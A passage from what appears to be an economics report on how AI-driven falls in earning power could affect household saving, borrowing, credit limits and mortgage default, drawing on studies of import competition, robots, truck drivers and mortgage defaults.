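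A two-year example with no interest illustrates the second reason. A household earns $120,000 this year, expects $130,000 next year and wants to spend the same amount in both, so it borrows $5,000 this year and spends $125,000 a year. If it learns that next year's pay will be only $84,000, it cuts its spending to $102,000 a year and saves $18,000 this year. A household with 25 working years left would save even more, because the lower pay would last for nearly all of them.

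This can happen even if pay doesn't fall. When Livshits and colleagues removed the usual rise in earnings over a career from their model, household debt dropped from 8.4% of earnings to 5.2%. The Slow illustration, in which a decade of 1% raises disappears, is a milder version of that experiment.

Uncertainty about future pay gives a household a separate reason to save, which economists call the precautionary motive. An extra dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so people who can't insure their pay save in case it falls. Suppose a household earning $120,000 has a 15% chance of earning $84,000 next year and an 85% chance of earning $120,000 again. Its expected pay is $114,600. If it were certain to earn that amount, it would save $2,700 this year to even out its spending. Because its pay is uncertain, it saves about $4,100, assuming the same degree of risk aversion as both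 bankruptcy models. The extra $1,400 is precautionary saving, and most households that save it would not have their pay cut.

More income risk doesn't always mean less debt. Livshits and colleagues found that as temporary swings in pay grew, households at first borrowed more to get through the bad years. Once the swings were larger than those in the paper's main estimates, households relied on savings instead and borrowed less.

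Caution also doesn't guarantee that total savings will grow. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models workers who move between low-skill and high-skill work and cannot insure against losing their skills. When automation makes it harder to move up and few people own the gains, households end up with less wealth, even though the added risk gives them a reason to save. With larger productivity gains and broader ownership, they end up with more. Bayraktar chose these conditions to show which assumptions matter. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

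Once the loss has happened, the household needs cash. If the household in the two-year example loses its job and finds another after six months at $84,000 a year, it earns $60,000 in the year of the search. To spend $72,000 in each year, it would have to borrow $12,000 in the first. Its required loan payments, about $32,700 a year, would take more than half of its wages in that first year.

### Smaller limits and unchanged debts

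The supply of and demand for credit can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose the household already owes $60,000 in unsecured debt. Before the job loss, it could borrow another $32,700 under the formula. Afterwards, even with the new job, it can borrow only $4,900 but wants $12,000. It has to cover the $7,100 gap by cutting its spending, selling something or missing payments.

A household that fears a pay cut but hasn't yet had one can be offered more credit than it wants. It wants to save, but a lender that hasn't noticed the threat to the household's occupation will offer as much credit as before, perhaps at the same rate. If threatened workers borrow less, the cause could be their own caution, their lenders' caution or both, and a fall in balances alone doesn't show which.

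The household's existing debt stays the same. Its mortgage and card balances total $408,000, which was 24% of its human capital before the 30% pay cut and is 34% afterwards. A fall in the limit can also lead a household to default on debt it would have repaid. A household with $80,000 of unsecured debt would repay it if default cost $92,700, but is better off defaulting if the cost falls to $64,900.

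How quickly lenders can react depends on the type of loan. In the bankruptcy models, every debt falls due after a single period, which is one year for Chatterjee and colleagues and three for Livshits and colleagues. Borrowers then have to renew at a rate that reflects their new prospects. With a fixed-rate mortgage, the lender cannot raise the rate or demand early repayment while the borrower keeps paying. Card issuers can quickly cut the unused part of a credit limit, but they have to wait for customers to repay what they already owe. A lender that spots a technology shock early can protect itself much more easily on new loans than on old ones.

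### What the models leave out

These models apply most directly to credit cards and personal loans, which make up about a tenth of American household debt. A home or a car backs most of the rest. Livshits and colleagues leave out houses and cars on the grounds that few bankruptcies yield anything for creditors to sell. That is reasonable for card lending, but a homeowner whose pay has fallen still has a house to pledge and a strong reason to keep it, so mortgage limits depend on the value of the home as well as the borrower's pay.

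Government guarantees further weaken the link between earnings and credit. Lochner and Monge-Naranjo assume in their model that federal student loans are always repaid and have a fixed dollar limit, so a fall in graduates' pay would not change that limit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees for mortgage guarantees that vary with factors such as credit score and down payment, but not with the borrower's occupation. Guarantees can keep credit available to workers whose earnings are at risk, but they shift the losses to the guarantor.

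Lenders in the models also know a lot about borrowers. In Livshits and colleagues' model, they see each borrower's age, total debt and the lasting part of the borrower's earnings. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, they see which of three broad groups a household belongs to, loosely the super-rich, white-collar workers and blue-collar workers. Real lenders often have only an old job title. Suppose that half of a lender's customers have a PD of 7% and half, in threatened occupations, have a PD of 15%, but the lender can't tell them apart. It has to charge everyone 18%, instead of 12.9% for the safer half and 23.5% for the rest. The loan is then a bargain for workers who know that their jobs are at risk, so they have more reason to take it than the safer customers. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a competitor would lure the safer customers away with a lower rate,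 but it could do that only if it could identify them.

For AI, the most important omission from Livshits and colleagues' model is a shock that hits many borrowers together. They assume that bad luck strikes households independently, so the share who default always matches what lenders expected, and lenders never make a loss overall. Suppose instead that a lender charges 12.9% because it expects 7% of borrowers to default, and a technology shock raises the default rate to 15%. The lender gets back 96 cents for every dollar it lent, when it needed $1.05 to break even. Making more loans of the same kind would increase the loss.

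Economists have since added recessions to models of this type to account for bad years that many borrowers share. A lasting fall in the price of a skill creates a further problem, because lenders estimate PD from the records of past borrowers. Those records come from accountants or programmers who were paid the old price for their skills, so lenders could need several years of defaults to learn what rate to charge.

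## Do people borrow more or less when their earning power is threatened?

People whose pay has already fallen tend to borrow more if they have something to borrow against. People who only expect their pay to fall may borrow less, but the evidence for that is thinner. Most of the evidence on actual losses comes from American factory regions and from Chinese cities that installed robots. The best evidence on expected losses comes from truck drivers who had friends in places where self-driving cars were on the road.

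### Borrowing after Chinese imports cut pay

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports to the United States grew very quickly. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) studies how the resulting loss of factory work affected borrowing. It uses shipping costs to isolate the effect, because weak local economies differ from strong ones in many ways that would distort a direct comparison of places with and without closures. Goods that are light for their price are cheap to ship, so their American makers faced the most new competition. From 1999 to 2007, China's share of US spending rose by about 6 percentage points in the industries with the lowest shipping costs and by 2 points in those with the highest.

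Barrot and colleagues combined these costs with the mix of industries in each of 732 commuting zones, groups of counties that form one local labour market. They measured both in 1998, before the surge. This measure of exposure did not predict mortgage borrowing in the 1990s and was unrelated to house price growth in the 2000s, so it isolates the effect of imports fairly well.

Household debt more than doubled almost everywhere in those eight years, and it grew 20 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of zones than in the least exposed. With controls for local differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure added 2 to 4 percentage points to debt growth. That is $470 to $950 on an average debt of $23,500, while the income lost over the period was about $2,100. New debt therefore replaced between a fifth and a half of the lost income. In a smaller survey that follows the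 same people over time, household spending did not fall significantly when income did.

People who had already borrowed took on almost all the extra debt, mainly by withdrawing home equity. An owner can do this by refinancing into a larger mortgage and keeping the difference in cash, or by opening a home equity line of credit. In exposed zones, more people applied to refinance, but the number applying for a loan to buy a home did not rise. Credit card balances and car loans showed no clear change. Exposure also did not affect small business lending, so people were probably not borrowing to start firms.

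The withdrawals depended on rising house prices. In areas where prices grew more slowly than the median, exposure to imports had no significant effect on equity withdrawal or on debt relative to income.

The example household owes $400,000 on a $500,000 home. Lenders commonly cap total mortgage debt at 80% of the home's value when an owner takes out cash, so the household can withdraw nothing. If the home gained 20% in value, the household could borrow another $80,000, enough to cover a little over two years of the $36,000 annual loss from a 30% pay cut.

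The household would still have to qualify for the larger mortgage, which costs $3,034 a month at 6.5%. With the card payments, its debt-service ratio would be 32% on the old salary but 46% on the new one, which is near the upper limit for most mortgage lenders. Someone with no job would have no wages to document. Homeowners can therefore withdraw equity most easily before they need the money.

### Mistaking a lasting loss for a temporary one

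Borrowing makes sense for someone who expects to recover. Barrot and colleagues use a standard model in which a household spreads its spending evenly over time and part of any pay cut remains from one year to the next. If ρ is the share that remains after a year and r is the interest rate, debt rises in the first year by

pay cut × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ/(1+r))

For the example household's $36,000 cut, with r at 5%, the formula gives these amounts:

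| Share of the cut that the household expects to remain after a year | Added debt in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | $36,000 |
| 50% | $34,400 |
| 90% | $25,200 |
| 99% | $6,300 |
| All of it | $0 |

The model leaves out precautionary saving and credit limits, but it shows how strongly borrowing depends on a household's forecast of its future pay. Borrowing in a year could differ by almost $19,000 between two households with the same pay cut if one expects its pay to recover slowly and the other expects hardly any recovery.

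Workers in the exposed areas seem to have been too hopeful about finding new work. Barrot and colleagues used the Health and Retirement Study, which asked older Americans how likely they would be to find an equally good job in the same line of work within a few months of losing theirs. The average answer was 49% in the most exposed third of areas and 47% in the least exposed. Among respondents who had left employment, 34% in the exposed areas were working two years later, compared with 44% elsewhere.

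These figures measure slightly different things, since the second counts any job and allows two years to find it. This probably understates the workers' optimism, although some of those who left work may have retired by choice. The survey covers 106 commuting zones, and the gap between expectation and outcome is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is suggestive.

A household may also borrow even when it knows the loss is permanent. Selling a house and moving children to another school is costly and slow, and some families would rather take on debt for a while. Barrot and colleagues mention this explanation but do not test it.

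After 2007, house prices fell, and the link between import exposure and debt growth disappeared even though Chinese imports kept growing. People's credit scores then fell more in exposed areas. By the paper's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the share of people with a delinquent mortgage between 2007 and 2011 by about 0.2 percentage points, from a base of 11.5%, and the share in foreclosure by about 0.3 points, from a base of 3.9%.

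It is hard to say how much of the damage the extra borrowing caused, because people in exposed areas also had lower incomes, which could lead to default too. The damage was worst where land or regulation restricts building. Those places had the largest equity withdrawals and, in many cases, the sharpest swings in house prices.

### Robots in Chinese cities

The American evidence comes from a housing boom, when banks lent freely. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, studied China, which has a very different credit system. They used survey data on the same families from 2010 to 2016, and estimated each city's exposure to industrial robots from the industries it had in 2000. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in Chinese industry, they used only the part of robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries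 in nine European countries.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered a worker's chance of having a job by 6 percentage points and cut hourly pay by about 9%, but household consumption did not fall. The share of households with non-mortgage debt rose by 1.9 percentage points, from just under 20%, and the average amount owed rose by about 10%. Households borrowed from banks and from friends and relatives.

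Giuntella and colleagues attribute the steady consumption to this borrowing, but the sums look too small to explain all of it. Average non-housing debt was about 2,800 yuan per person, so a 10% increase is roughly 280 yuan, less than 2% of a year's consumption. The increase in the amount of debt also stops being statistically significant when they compare each household only with itself over time. Longer hours probably contributed more to steady consumption, since people who kept their jobs worked about 14% more hours and earned roughly as much in a year as before.

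In both studies, earnings fell, spending held up and debt rose. The Chinese results show that this can happen without home equity, though the borrowing was much smaller.

### Truck drivers and self-driving cars

People who fear a loss that hasn't happened yet are harder to study, because their pay looks normal and researchers seldom know what they expect. Salman (2026), in *Essays in Household Finance*, looked for workers who had more reason than their neighbours to worry. Waymo, the self-driving car company, began public trials in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017 and in San Francisco in 2021. Its cars carry passengers, but a truck driver who hears about them may conclude that driverless trucks are coming.

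Waymo chose where to operate, which could bias a comparison of drivers inside and outside its service areas. Salman's main evidence therefore comes from New York State, thousands of kilometres from the trials. Salman measured how strongly each New York zip code was connected to the places with driverless cars, using Facebook's published index of how likely its users in any two places are to be friends, and then compared zip codes within the same county.

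Where those ties were one standard deviation stronger, the share of new driving licences that allowed the holder to drive a tractor-trailer fell by 0.23 percentage points, or 9% of its average. For drivers aged 42 or younger, it fell by 0.41 points. The ties had no similar effect on licences for buses and smaller trucks, whose drivers spend more of their day on tasks that a self-driving vehicle cannot do. Ties to places that resembled Phoenix and San Francisco but had no trials made no significant difference. In the California zip codes that Waymo entered, the share of commercial licences also fell, by 0.6 to 1 percentage point from an average of 2.8%.

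These results are good evidence that some people avoided or left an occupation because they thought it had a poor future. Drivers who stayed worked about 1% more hours a week and earned about 3% more a year, according to the American Community Survey. Salman attributes the longer hours to precautionary saving, but they could also be the result of fewer drivers sharing the same amount of freight.

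The evidence on mortgages is weaker. Homeowning drivers in areas with stronger ties to the trials were less likely to have a mortgage, but the estimate (−0.26, standard error 0.15) is significant only at the 10% level, and Salman does not state its unit. In the same table, the estimate for drivers' share of the workforce is in percentage points. If the mortgage estimate is too, the effect is very small, since 68% of homeowning drivers have a mortgage. If it is a proportion, it implies a fall of 26 percentage points, which is too large to believe.

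The measure also fits the question poorly. It covers mortgages that owners already have, so it cannot distinguish a driver who decided not to borrow from one who paid off a loan early. A driver who chose to keep renting would not appear in it. It also cannot separate drivers who chose not to borrow from those whom lenders refused. The data end in 2021, only months after the San Francisco trials began. The survey interviews different people each year, so some of the change could come from a shift in who was still driving. However, falling income is an unlikely cause, because earnings were rising.

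Drivers' everyday shopping shows little sign of caution. In a panel of 2,365 households headed by men in driving and related occupations, those with stronger ties to San Francisco kept spending about the same on groceries and other everyday goods after the trials began there. Their monthly spending on alcohol and tobacco rose by $2.60, or 15%, which Salman takes as a sign of anxiety. The panel does not include cars, holidays or housing, which a worried household would probably cut first. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston also finds that households change their spending little when the risk of unemployment rises in their occupation.

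Investment choices may be more sensitive than borrowing to threats to earning power. In *Do Robots Increase Wealth Dispersion?*, Francisco Gomes, Thomas Jansson and Yigitcan Karabulut found that Swedish workers more exposed to automation built up less wealth, partly because they moved money out of the stock market. Moving out of stocks is a cautious response to riskier pay, but it can leave a family with less to fall back on if its income falls.

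### Why the results differ

A few features of each case account for most of the differences.

| Who was affected | Had earnings fallen? | What could they borrow against? | What happened to borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US factory regions with fast-rising house prices | Yes | Homes gaining value | Rose clearly |
| US factory regions with slow-rising house prices | Yes | Homes with little new equity | Little change relative to income |
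| Chinese cities with more robots | Yes, through fewer jobs and lower hourly pay | Not measured; the study covers debt other than home loans | Rose modestly |
| US drivers with ties to self-driving trials | No, earnings rose | Their homes, if they owned them | May have fallen slightly |

Whether the loss has arrived seems to matter most. The factory workers and the Chinese families needed cash, while the drivers still had their full pay and could prepare. This fits the theory that people save before a loss and borrow after it. Total debt can therefore be a poor guide to how many households are in trouble. In section three's examples, a household facing a 15% chance of a pay cut saves about $4,100 in a year, and a household that has gone six months without work wants to borrow $12,000. If 15 households in every 100 are displaced, as in the Sharp illustration, and the other 85 are still worried,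 the displaced want to borrow $180,000 and the rest save about $350,000. Total debt could fall if the worried households used their savings to pay down loans, even as the households most likely to default owed more.

Home equity limits how much people can borrow after a loss of earnings. A displaced worker with substantial home equity can offer a lender collateral that does not depend on having a job. Renters and recent buyers must rely on cards, personal loans or relatives, and section three showed that they can get little unsecured credit once their earnings fall.

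In the American regions most exposed to imports, lenders turned down a larger share of refinancing applications, so they seem to have noticed some of the added risk. Households there still borrowed more, probably because rising house prices reassured lenders about the collateral.

European lenders may pay attention to a borrower's occupation itself. In *Job polarisation and household borrowing*, Cantarella and Kavonius (2024) combined a 2017 survey of household finances in the euro area with data on changes in each occupation's share of total working hours. Job polarisation is the shrinking of middle-skilled work relative to high- and low-skilled work. They counted a household as credit-constrained if, in the past three years, a lender had refused it credit or offered less than it asked for, or if it had not applied because it expected a refusal.

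Households in shrinking occupations were more often constrained than others with the same income, contract type and experience. If an occupation's share of national working hours fell by one percentage point over five years, the chance of being constrained was about 0.8 percentage points higher. This effect is modest, since a one-point fall is large for most of the study's 43 occupational groups. Changes over fifteen years, which the study could measure only for broad groups of occupations, showed no consistent relationship with being constrained.

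People who thought their chance of losing their job in the next year was 30 percentage points higher were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be constrained. Cantarella and Kavonius find that an occupation's decline matters more for what lenders offer, while a worker's sense of security matters more for whether they apply. They do not claim that either causes the difference. Workers in declining occupations may differ in ways that the survey misses, and the loans date from 2014 to 2017, when European interest rates were extremely low.

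American lenders may be slower to react, because they rarely update the job title on an old application. *Can the Unemployed Borrow?*, by Carter Braxton, Kyle Herkenhoff and Gordon Phillips, found that Americans keep considerable access to credit after losing a job. Those with unused credit borrow more, while those already at their limits tend to default. An open credit line therefore works as a kind of insurance that the lender agreed to before it knew about the job loss.

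### Would salaried professionals do the same?

Most people in these studies do not do the kind of work AI does best. Only 12% of the drivers in Salman's survey data have a college degree. In China, robots had no significant effect on the jobs or hourly pay of workers with three or more years of college. The size of these effects is therefore weak evidence about accountants or programmers, although their need for cash after a job loss would be much the same.

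Some evidence suggests that professionals would borrow more than factory workers did. Barrot and colleagues found that debt rose most among middle-aged people with fairly high credit scores who lived in better-paid and better-educated zip codes. The differences between groups are only weakly significant, and income and education are zip-code averages rather than data on individual borrowers. Still, lenders most readily offer credit to these people, who often have more home equity to withdraw. Barrot and colleagues suggest that they also borrowed more because educated workers displaced by imports usually found work in other industries, and so were right to treat the loss as temporary. Professionals whose skills lose value because of AI might mistakenly borrow on the same assumption.

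Professionals also have more savings to use before they borrow. Only 7% of the drivers report any investment income, whereas a well-paid household may own shares that it can sell. Those shares might gain value if AI raised company profits. But pensions are harder to draw on, and shares in an employer that is cutting staff may lose value just when the household needs the money.

The Chinese workers and the truck drivers who kept their jobs worked longer hours, and in China this seems to have protected annual earnings. Longer hours would help salaried workers less, because they usually earn nothing extra for them, at least until the next bonus or promotion. Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited by Salman, also found longer hours in AI-exposed occupations, but they attribute them to higher productivity and closer monitoring. Without paid overtime, a professional whose salary falls has to find a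 second source of income, cut spending or use savings and credit.

House prices are the largest uncertainty. Import competition hurt many regions during a national housing boom, and how badly it hurt a region was unrelated to how much house prices rose there. AI might lower house prices where it lowers pay, because well-paid office work is concentrated in a few expensive cities, where the people losing pay would also be the main buyers of each other's homes. If prices fell with salaries, owners would lose their equity when they most wanted to borrow against it, as American owners did after 2007.

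If house prices held up, professionals could hide lost earnings for years by borrowing against their homes. A lender that approves a larger mortgage usually sees a good credit score, a valuable house and the latest pay slip. It may not find out whether the cash will pay for a new kitchen or replace a salary the household expects to lose.

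## When would mortgage borrowers stop paying?

Most people who stop paying a mortgage have run short of cash. Owing more than the home is worth (negative equity) makes default more likely, but few people who can afford their payments stop paying for that reason alone. For the example household, a year without work would probably carry a higher risk of default at first than a permanent 30% pay cut, even though the pay cut costs far more in the long run. A household whose pay has fallen for good can often keep up its payments for a year or two. After that it may have to sell, which works only if the home sells for enough to repay the loan.

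### Three explanations of default

In a strategic default, the borrower could keep paying but stops because the home is worth less than the loan. The first models of strategic default treated a mortgage as an option to give up the house instead of repaying the loan, so the borrower's income didn't matter. In a cash-flow default, a job loss, illness or divorce leaves the borrower unable to pay, whatever the home is worth. In a double-trigger default, the borrower can't make the payments and can't sell the home for enough to clear the debt.

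| Type of borrower | Loses income, home worth more than the loan | Keeps income, home worth less than the loan | Loses income, home worth less than the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Pays | Defaults | Defaults |
| Cash-flow | Defaults | Pays | Defaults |
| Double-trigger | Pays | Pays | Defaults |

All three types of borrower default when they lose income and also owe more than their house is worth. Both happened to millions of people after 2007, so an unemployed borrower who defaulted on an underwater mortgage then could have been any of the three types. But if AI lowered pay and not house prices, only the cash-flow borrowers would default. If it lowered house prices in a city where most people kept their salaries, only the strategic borrowers would.

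### Why people defaulted after 2007

At one large bank in 2011, 8.7% of borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth defaulted, compared with 1.2% of those who owed no more than 80% of their home's value. Many economists took gaps like this as a sign that people were choosing to default even though they could afford to pay. They could not check this because mortgage records don't include borrowers' current income.

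Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, used JPMorgan Chase records that linked 3.2 million mortgages to the same customers' checking accounts. They counted three missed payments as a default. Between 2008 and 2015, their sample had 52,519 defaults by underwater borrowers and 86,693 by borrowers who still had equity. Borrowers with equity had nothing to gain by giving up a house worth more than the debt, so they must have defaulted for some other reason, usually a loss of income. Their bank accounts show what such a default normally looks like.

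By the time these borrowers with equity defaulted, their monthly income had fallen by 92.8% of a mortgage payment. The income of underwater defaulters had fallen by 87.1% of a payment. Among all underwater borrowers, most of whom kept paying, it had fallen by only 0.9%. If the underwater defaulters had all been strategic, their income should have looked like that of other underwater borrowers. If they had all been in trouble, it should have fallen as far as it did for the defaulters with equity. It went 94% of the way:

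(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 0.94

Ganong and Noel estimated that 6% of underwater defaults were strategic, compared with earlier estimates of 30% to 70%. They then used regional differences in how much house prices swing to estimate the effect of negative equity. They concluded that about 30% of underwater defaults would not have happened if the borrowers had had equity. Subtracting the strategic 6% leaves 24% that required both negative equity and a cash-flow shock. The other 70% were cash-flow defaults.

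The method assumes that a job loss or similar event costs underwater borrowers as much income, on average, as it costs borrowers with equity. This assumption might fail if owners with equity sold their homes after the worst losses and so never appeared among the defaulters. The two groups' income changes should then be spread differently, but they are not. Strategic default was no more common in states where a lender can take the house but not the borrower's other assets. It became noticeable only among people whose loans were more than twice the value of their homes. For the example household to reach that point, its $500,000 home would have to fall in value to less than $200,000.

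The penalty formula in section three would predict far more borrowers walking away than this. Ganong and Noel find that a standard model matches the data only if borrowers dislike defaulting on a mortgage as much as permanently losing a quarter of their consumption. Their reasons probably include attachment to their home and neighbourhood as well as the damage to their credit record.

Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, reached a seemingly opposite answer. They drew up budgets for 7,404 households with mortgages in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, for 2009, 2011 and 2013. About 38% of the defaulters had enough income to pay the mortgage and still spend as much on other things as they had the year before, and Gerardi and colleagues regarded this group as having strategic motives. Almost 30% would have had to live below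 a subsistence budget to keep paying. The remaining third would have had to cut back, but not that far.

Much of the disagreement comes from what income data leave out. *What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) uses a federal survey of mortgage borrowers linked to their loan records, including about 1,400 people who had fallen at least 90 days behind, mostly between 2014 and 2018. About a third of them reported no loss of income, pay or working hours, much as in the earlier data. But 92% said they had worried about their payments or struggled to make them, and almost all of those blamed a specific event. Nearly two thirds of them named an unexpected expense, which would not appear in income data. Some had already raised their income to cope, and 54% of those who had struggled without a substantial drop in income had worked longer hours, taken a second job or found a new one. Low estimates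 that about 4% of the defaults were strategic.

Borrowers might invent a hardship to avoid admitting that they walked away, so Low checked their credit records. Among defaulters with little or no equity, 86% had also fallen at least 60 days behind on some other debt, compared with 88% of those with more equity. People who were simply abandoning a bad investment would have had no reason to stop paying their other bills. These borrowers defaulted in a better economy than the one after 2007, but Ganong and Noel found much the same during the crash.

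### Most people who can't afford the mortgage still pay it

Defaulters have usually lost income, but most people who lose income may still keep paying. Gerardi and colleagues found that 80% of the borrowers who would have to cut their spending to subsistence level to pay the mortgage were up to date on their payments. They also estimated how the chance of being at least 60 days late depended on equity and on residual income, the money left after the mortgage payment.

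| Loan as a share of home value | Borrower with high residual income | Borrower with low residual income |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 3% | 10% |
| 125% | about 5% | 17% |

Going from plenty of spare income to very little raises the risk of default by seven percentage points for an owner with equity and by twelve for one who is underwater. Going underwater adds only two points for an owner with plenty of spare income. Losing a job raised the risk about as much as a 35-point fall in equity, which would take the example household's loan-to-value ratio from 80% to 115%. In an earlier version of the paper, Gerardi and colleagues found that households with an unemployed head were about three times as likely to default as those with an employed one.

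They also estimate that a 10% drop in residual income raises the chance of default by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. A 30% pay cut would lower the example household's residual income by about 40%, from $7,470 a month before tax to $4,470. Scaling the estimates in proportion gives an increase of 4 to 10 points. This is a rough guide, since the estimates may not hold for such a large fall, but on any of these figures a large majority of households with a 30% pay cut would keep paying.

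Job loss has had a smaller effect in Germany. In *Late payments on mortgage loans and unemployment*, Möhlmann and Vogel (2024) used annual surveys that followed the same people from 2006 onward, with about 30,000 observations of people in mortgaged homes. They compared each person only with themselves at other times and found that becoming unemployed raised the chance of a late mortgage payment by two percentage points. The effect grew the longer the person stayed out of work.

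German owners have protections that Americans often lack. Unemployment insurance replaces 60% to 67% of previous net pay for up to a year, most mortgages have fixed rates, and the typical owner has liquid assets worth about a third of the debt. Lenders can pursue a defaulter's other property, so owners have a strong reason to pay the mortgage first. But after the first year, benefits drop to a basic minimum that only households with little income and wealth can get. For a German professional with a large mortgage, long unemployment could be much worse than the two-point average suggests.

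Möhlmann and Vogel found that unemployment raised the odds of a late payment disproportionately among people whose debt payments took 30% to 40% of their after-tax income. The example household's mortgage alone takes 34% of its take-home pay.

### How long savings last

The household's mortgage payment of $2,528 a month is 25% of its pre-tax pay at full salary, 36% after a 30% pay cut and 51% after a 50% cut. The minimum payment on its credit cards adds two to four percentage points.

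Whether the household can keep paying depends on its other spending and its savings. Suppose it has $20,000 in the bank, which the earlier calculations left out, and can live on $3,500 a month before loan payments. That $3,500 includes $700 for property tax and home insurance. With loan and credit card payments, it needs $6,228 a month. The table assumes that taxes fall slightly faster than pay, and that a household with no wages gets $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits.

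| | Take-home income a month | Monthly shortfall | How long $20,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay | $7,500 | none | Indefinitely |
| 30% pay cut | $5,400 | $830 | 24 months |
| 50% pay cut | $4,000 | $2,230 | 9 months |
| No wages | $2,000 | $4,230 | Less than 5 months |

Most people who default have far less than $20,000 to fall back on. Six months before default, borrowers in Ganong and Noel's sample had an average of $1,500 to $1,800 in the bank. With $1,700, the example household would last two months after a 30% pay cut and less than two weeks with no wages.

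The date of the mortgage matters nearly as much as the size of the pay cut. If the household had borrowed the same $400,000 at 3%, a common rate in 2021, it would pay $1,686 a month. After a 30% pay cut, its income would almost exactly cover its costs, and it could stay in the home indefinitely. At 6.5%, the same pay cut would leave it $830 short each month, and it would have to move.

### When selling beats defaulting

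An owner with equity can sell before running out of money. Low treats a borrower as effectively underwater when the loan exceeds 90% of the home's value, which allows about 10% for agents' fees and other selling costs. If the example household sold at today's value, it would receive $450,000 after those costs and have $50,000 left after repaying the loan. It could then pay off its card debt and rent a home for $2,200 a month. With no property tax or home insurance to pay, it would have about $400 left over each month on the reduced salary, instead of falling $830 short.

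In the foreclosure in section one, the discounted sale price and the costs would leave the household with nothing. The financial benefit of defaulting is free housing until the foreclosure is complete. A year of this would save the household $26,400 in rent, well short of the $50,000 it would get from selling the home. That gap would shrink quickly if home prices fell.

| Fall in the home's price | Sale price | Proceeds after selling costs | Left after repaying $400,000 |
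|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $475,000 | $427,500 | $27,500 |
| 11% | $444,400 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| 15% | $425,000 | $382,500 | −$17,500 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $360,000 | −$40,000 |

After a 5% fall in price, a sale would leave the household with about as much money as a year of free housing is worth, but default would also damage its credit record. Section three's lowest estimate of that damage is about $22,700 after a 30% pay cut. At that estimate, selling is the better choice until prices have fallen by about 10%. At the middle estimate, $64,900, the household should be willing to sell even after a fall of nearly 20%, but it would have to bring almost $40,000 in cash to the sale. A household that has been living on its savings won't have that. It can then sell only if the lender agrees to accept less than the full debt, which is called a short sale.

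This arithmetic implies that owners with equity should almost never lose their homes, and most economic models assume the same, but in practice they often do. Using price indices for individual neighbourhoods to update home values, Low found that only 52% of foreclosed owners were effectively underwater. Also counting as underwater everyone who reported disaster damage raised the share only to 57%. The survey included about 150 foreclosures, so these percentages are imprecise, but they agree with larger studies. Roughly half of the people who lost their homes could apparently have sold them, repaid the loan and kept some money.

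It isn't clear why some borrowers with home equity go through foreclosure instead of selling. Selling takes months, and the owner may not find a buyer before foreclosure. People without a job can rarely borrow against their equity. Some owners stop maintaining the house, and unpaid interest and legal fees add to the debt, so equity they had when they first missed a payment may be gone by foreclosure. Others probably don't sell because they expect to find work soon.

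### If the old salary never comes back

Waiting to sell the home makes sense when a loss of income is temporary. A household that loses its wages for six months and then returns to full pay needs about $25,000 to get through, and $20,000 in savings covers most of that. The household can cover the rest by cutting spending further or borrowing from relatives, and selling the home would have been an expensive mistake.

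After a permanent 30% cut, the same savings let the household keep the house for two years. At the end it is still $830 short each month and has paid off only about $9,200 of the mortgage. If it sold then at an unchanged price, it would have about $59,000, compared with $70,000 (including its savings) had it sold at once. If prices had fallen 5% during the wait, it would have $37,000. Two more years in the home might be worth the loss to a family with children in school, but the longer it waits, the smaller the price fall that would leave it unable to sell and repay the mortgage.

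Probably few of the borrowers in these studies faced a loss of this kind, since the studies mix job losses with illness, divorce and unexpected expenses. Low's comparison of defaulters who caught up with those who lost their homes hints at what a lasting loss does. Job loss and unexpected expenses were notably less common among those who lost their homes, while illness and especially divorce were more common. This is probably because most people who lost a job found another, while a divorce or a disability lowered a household's income for years. An accountant whose skills had lost a third of their value would have a job but a lower income indefinitely, which is more like the lasting loss from divorce or disability than a temporary job loss.

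A permanent loss could still cause fewer defaults than these comparisons suggest if people recognise it early and sell. Section four's evidence is discouraging, because workers in the regions most exposed to Chinese imports seem to have overestimated their chances of finding equivalent work. People who expect their old pay to return will spend their savings first and may also borrow against the house. In section four's example, a household borrows another $80,000 against a home that has risen in value to $600,000. An 11% fall in prices is then enough to prevent it from repaying its loan by selling, whereas without the extra borrowing it could still have done so after a 26% fall.

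Selling also gets harder when many people in one city need to do it at once, because each extra home on the market lowers the price the others can get. Section eight covers how far prices could fall. After selling costs, an 11% fall would wipe out the rest of a 20% down payment, and prices in some cities have already fallen further for reasons that need not involve AI. *November ICE Mortgage Monitor* (McBride, 2026), which uses data from the mortgage technology company ICE, reports that Austin prices in autumn 2026 were 23.4% below their recent peak. Someone who bought there at the peak with 20% down would now owe roughly what the home is worth. Seattle had the largest fall of any big market over the past year, at 4%.

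### How much protection borrowers have now

Most American mortgage borrowers could sell their homes and repay their loans. They had $17.5 trillion in home equity in the third quarter of 2026, and on average each could withdraw $204,000 and keep 20% equity. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Home-Price Growth Eases to 1%; Q3 Underwater Share Highest Since 2018* (2026), 1.1 million borrowers, or 2%, owed more than their homes were worth. But the protection from home equity is shrinking. Prices rose by only 1% in the year to October, less than inflation, and the share of owners with very large equity is falling, according to Sinnock's *Share of equity rich, mortgaged properties nears 5-year low* (2026).

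ICE also counted 362,000 borrowers in the third quarter who were both underwater and at least three payments behind, up from 208,000 a year earlier. They made up about a third of all underwater borrowers. Some of them probably went underwater because they had stopped paying, and the missed interest and fees were added to their debt.

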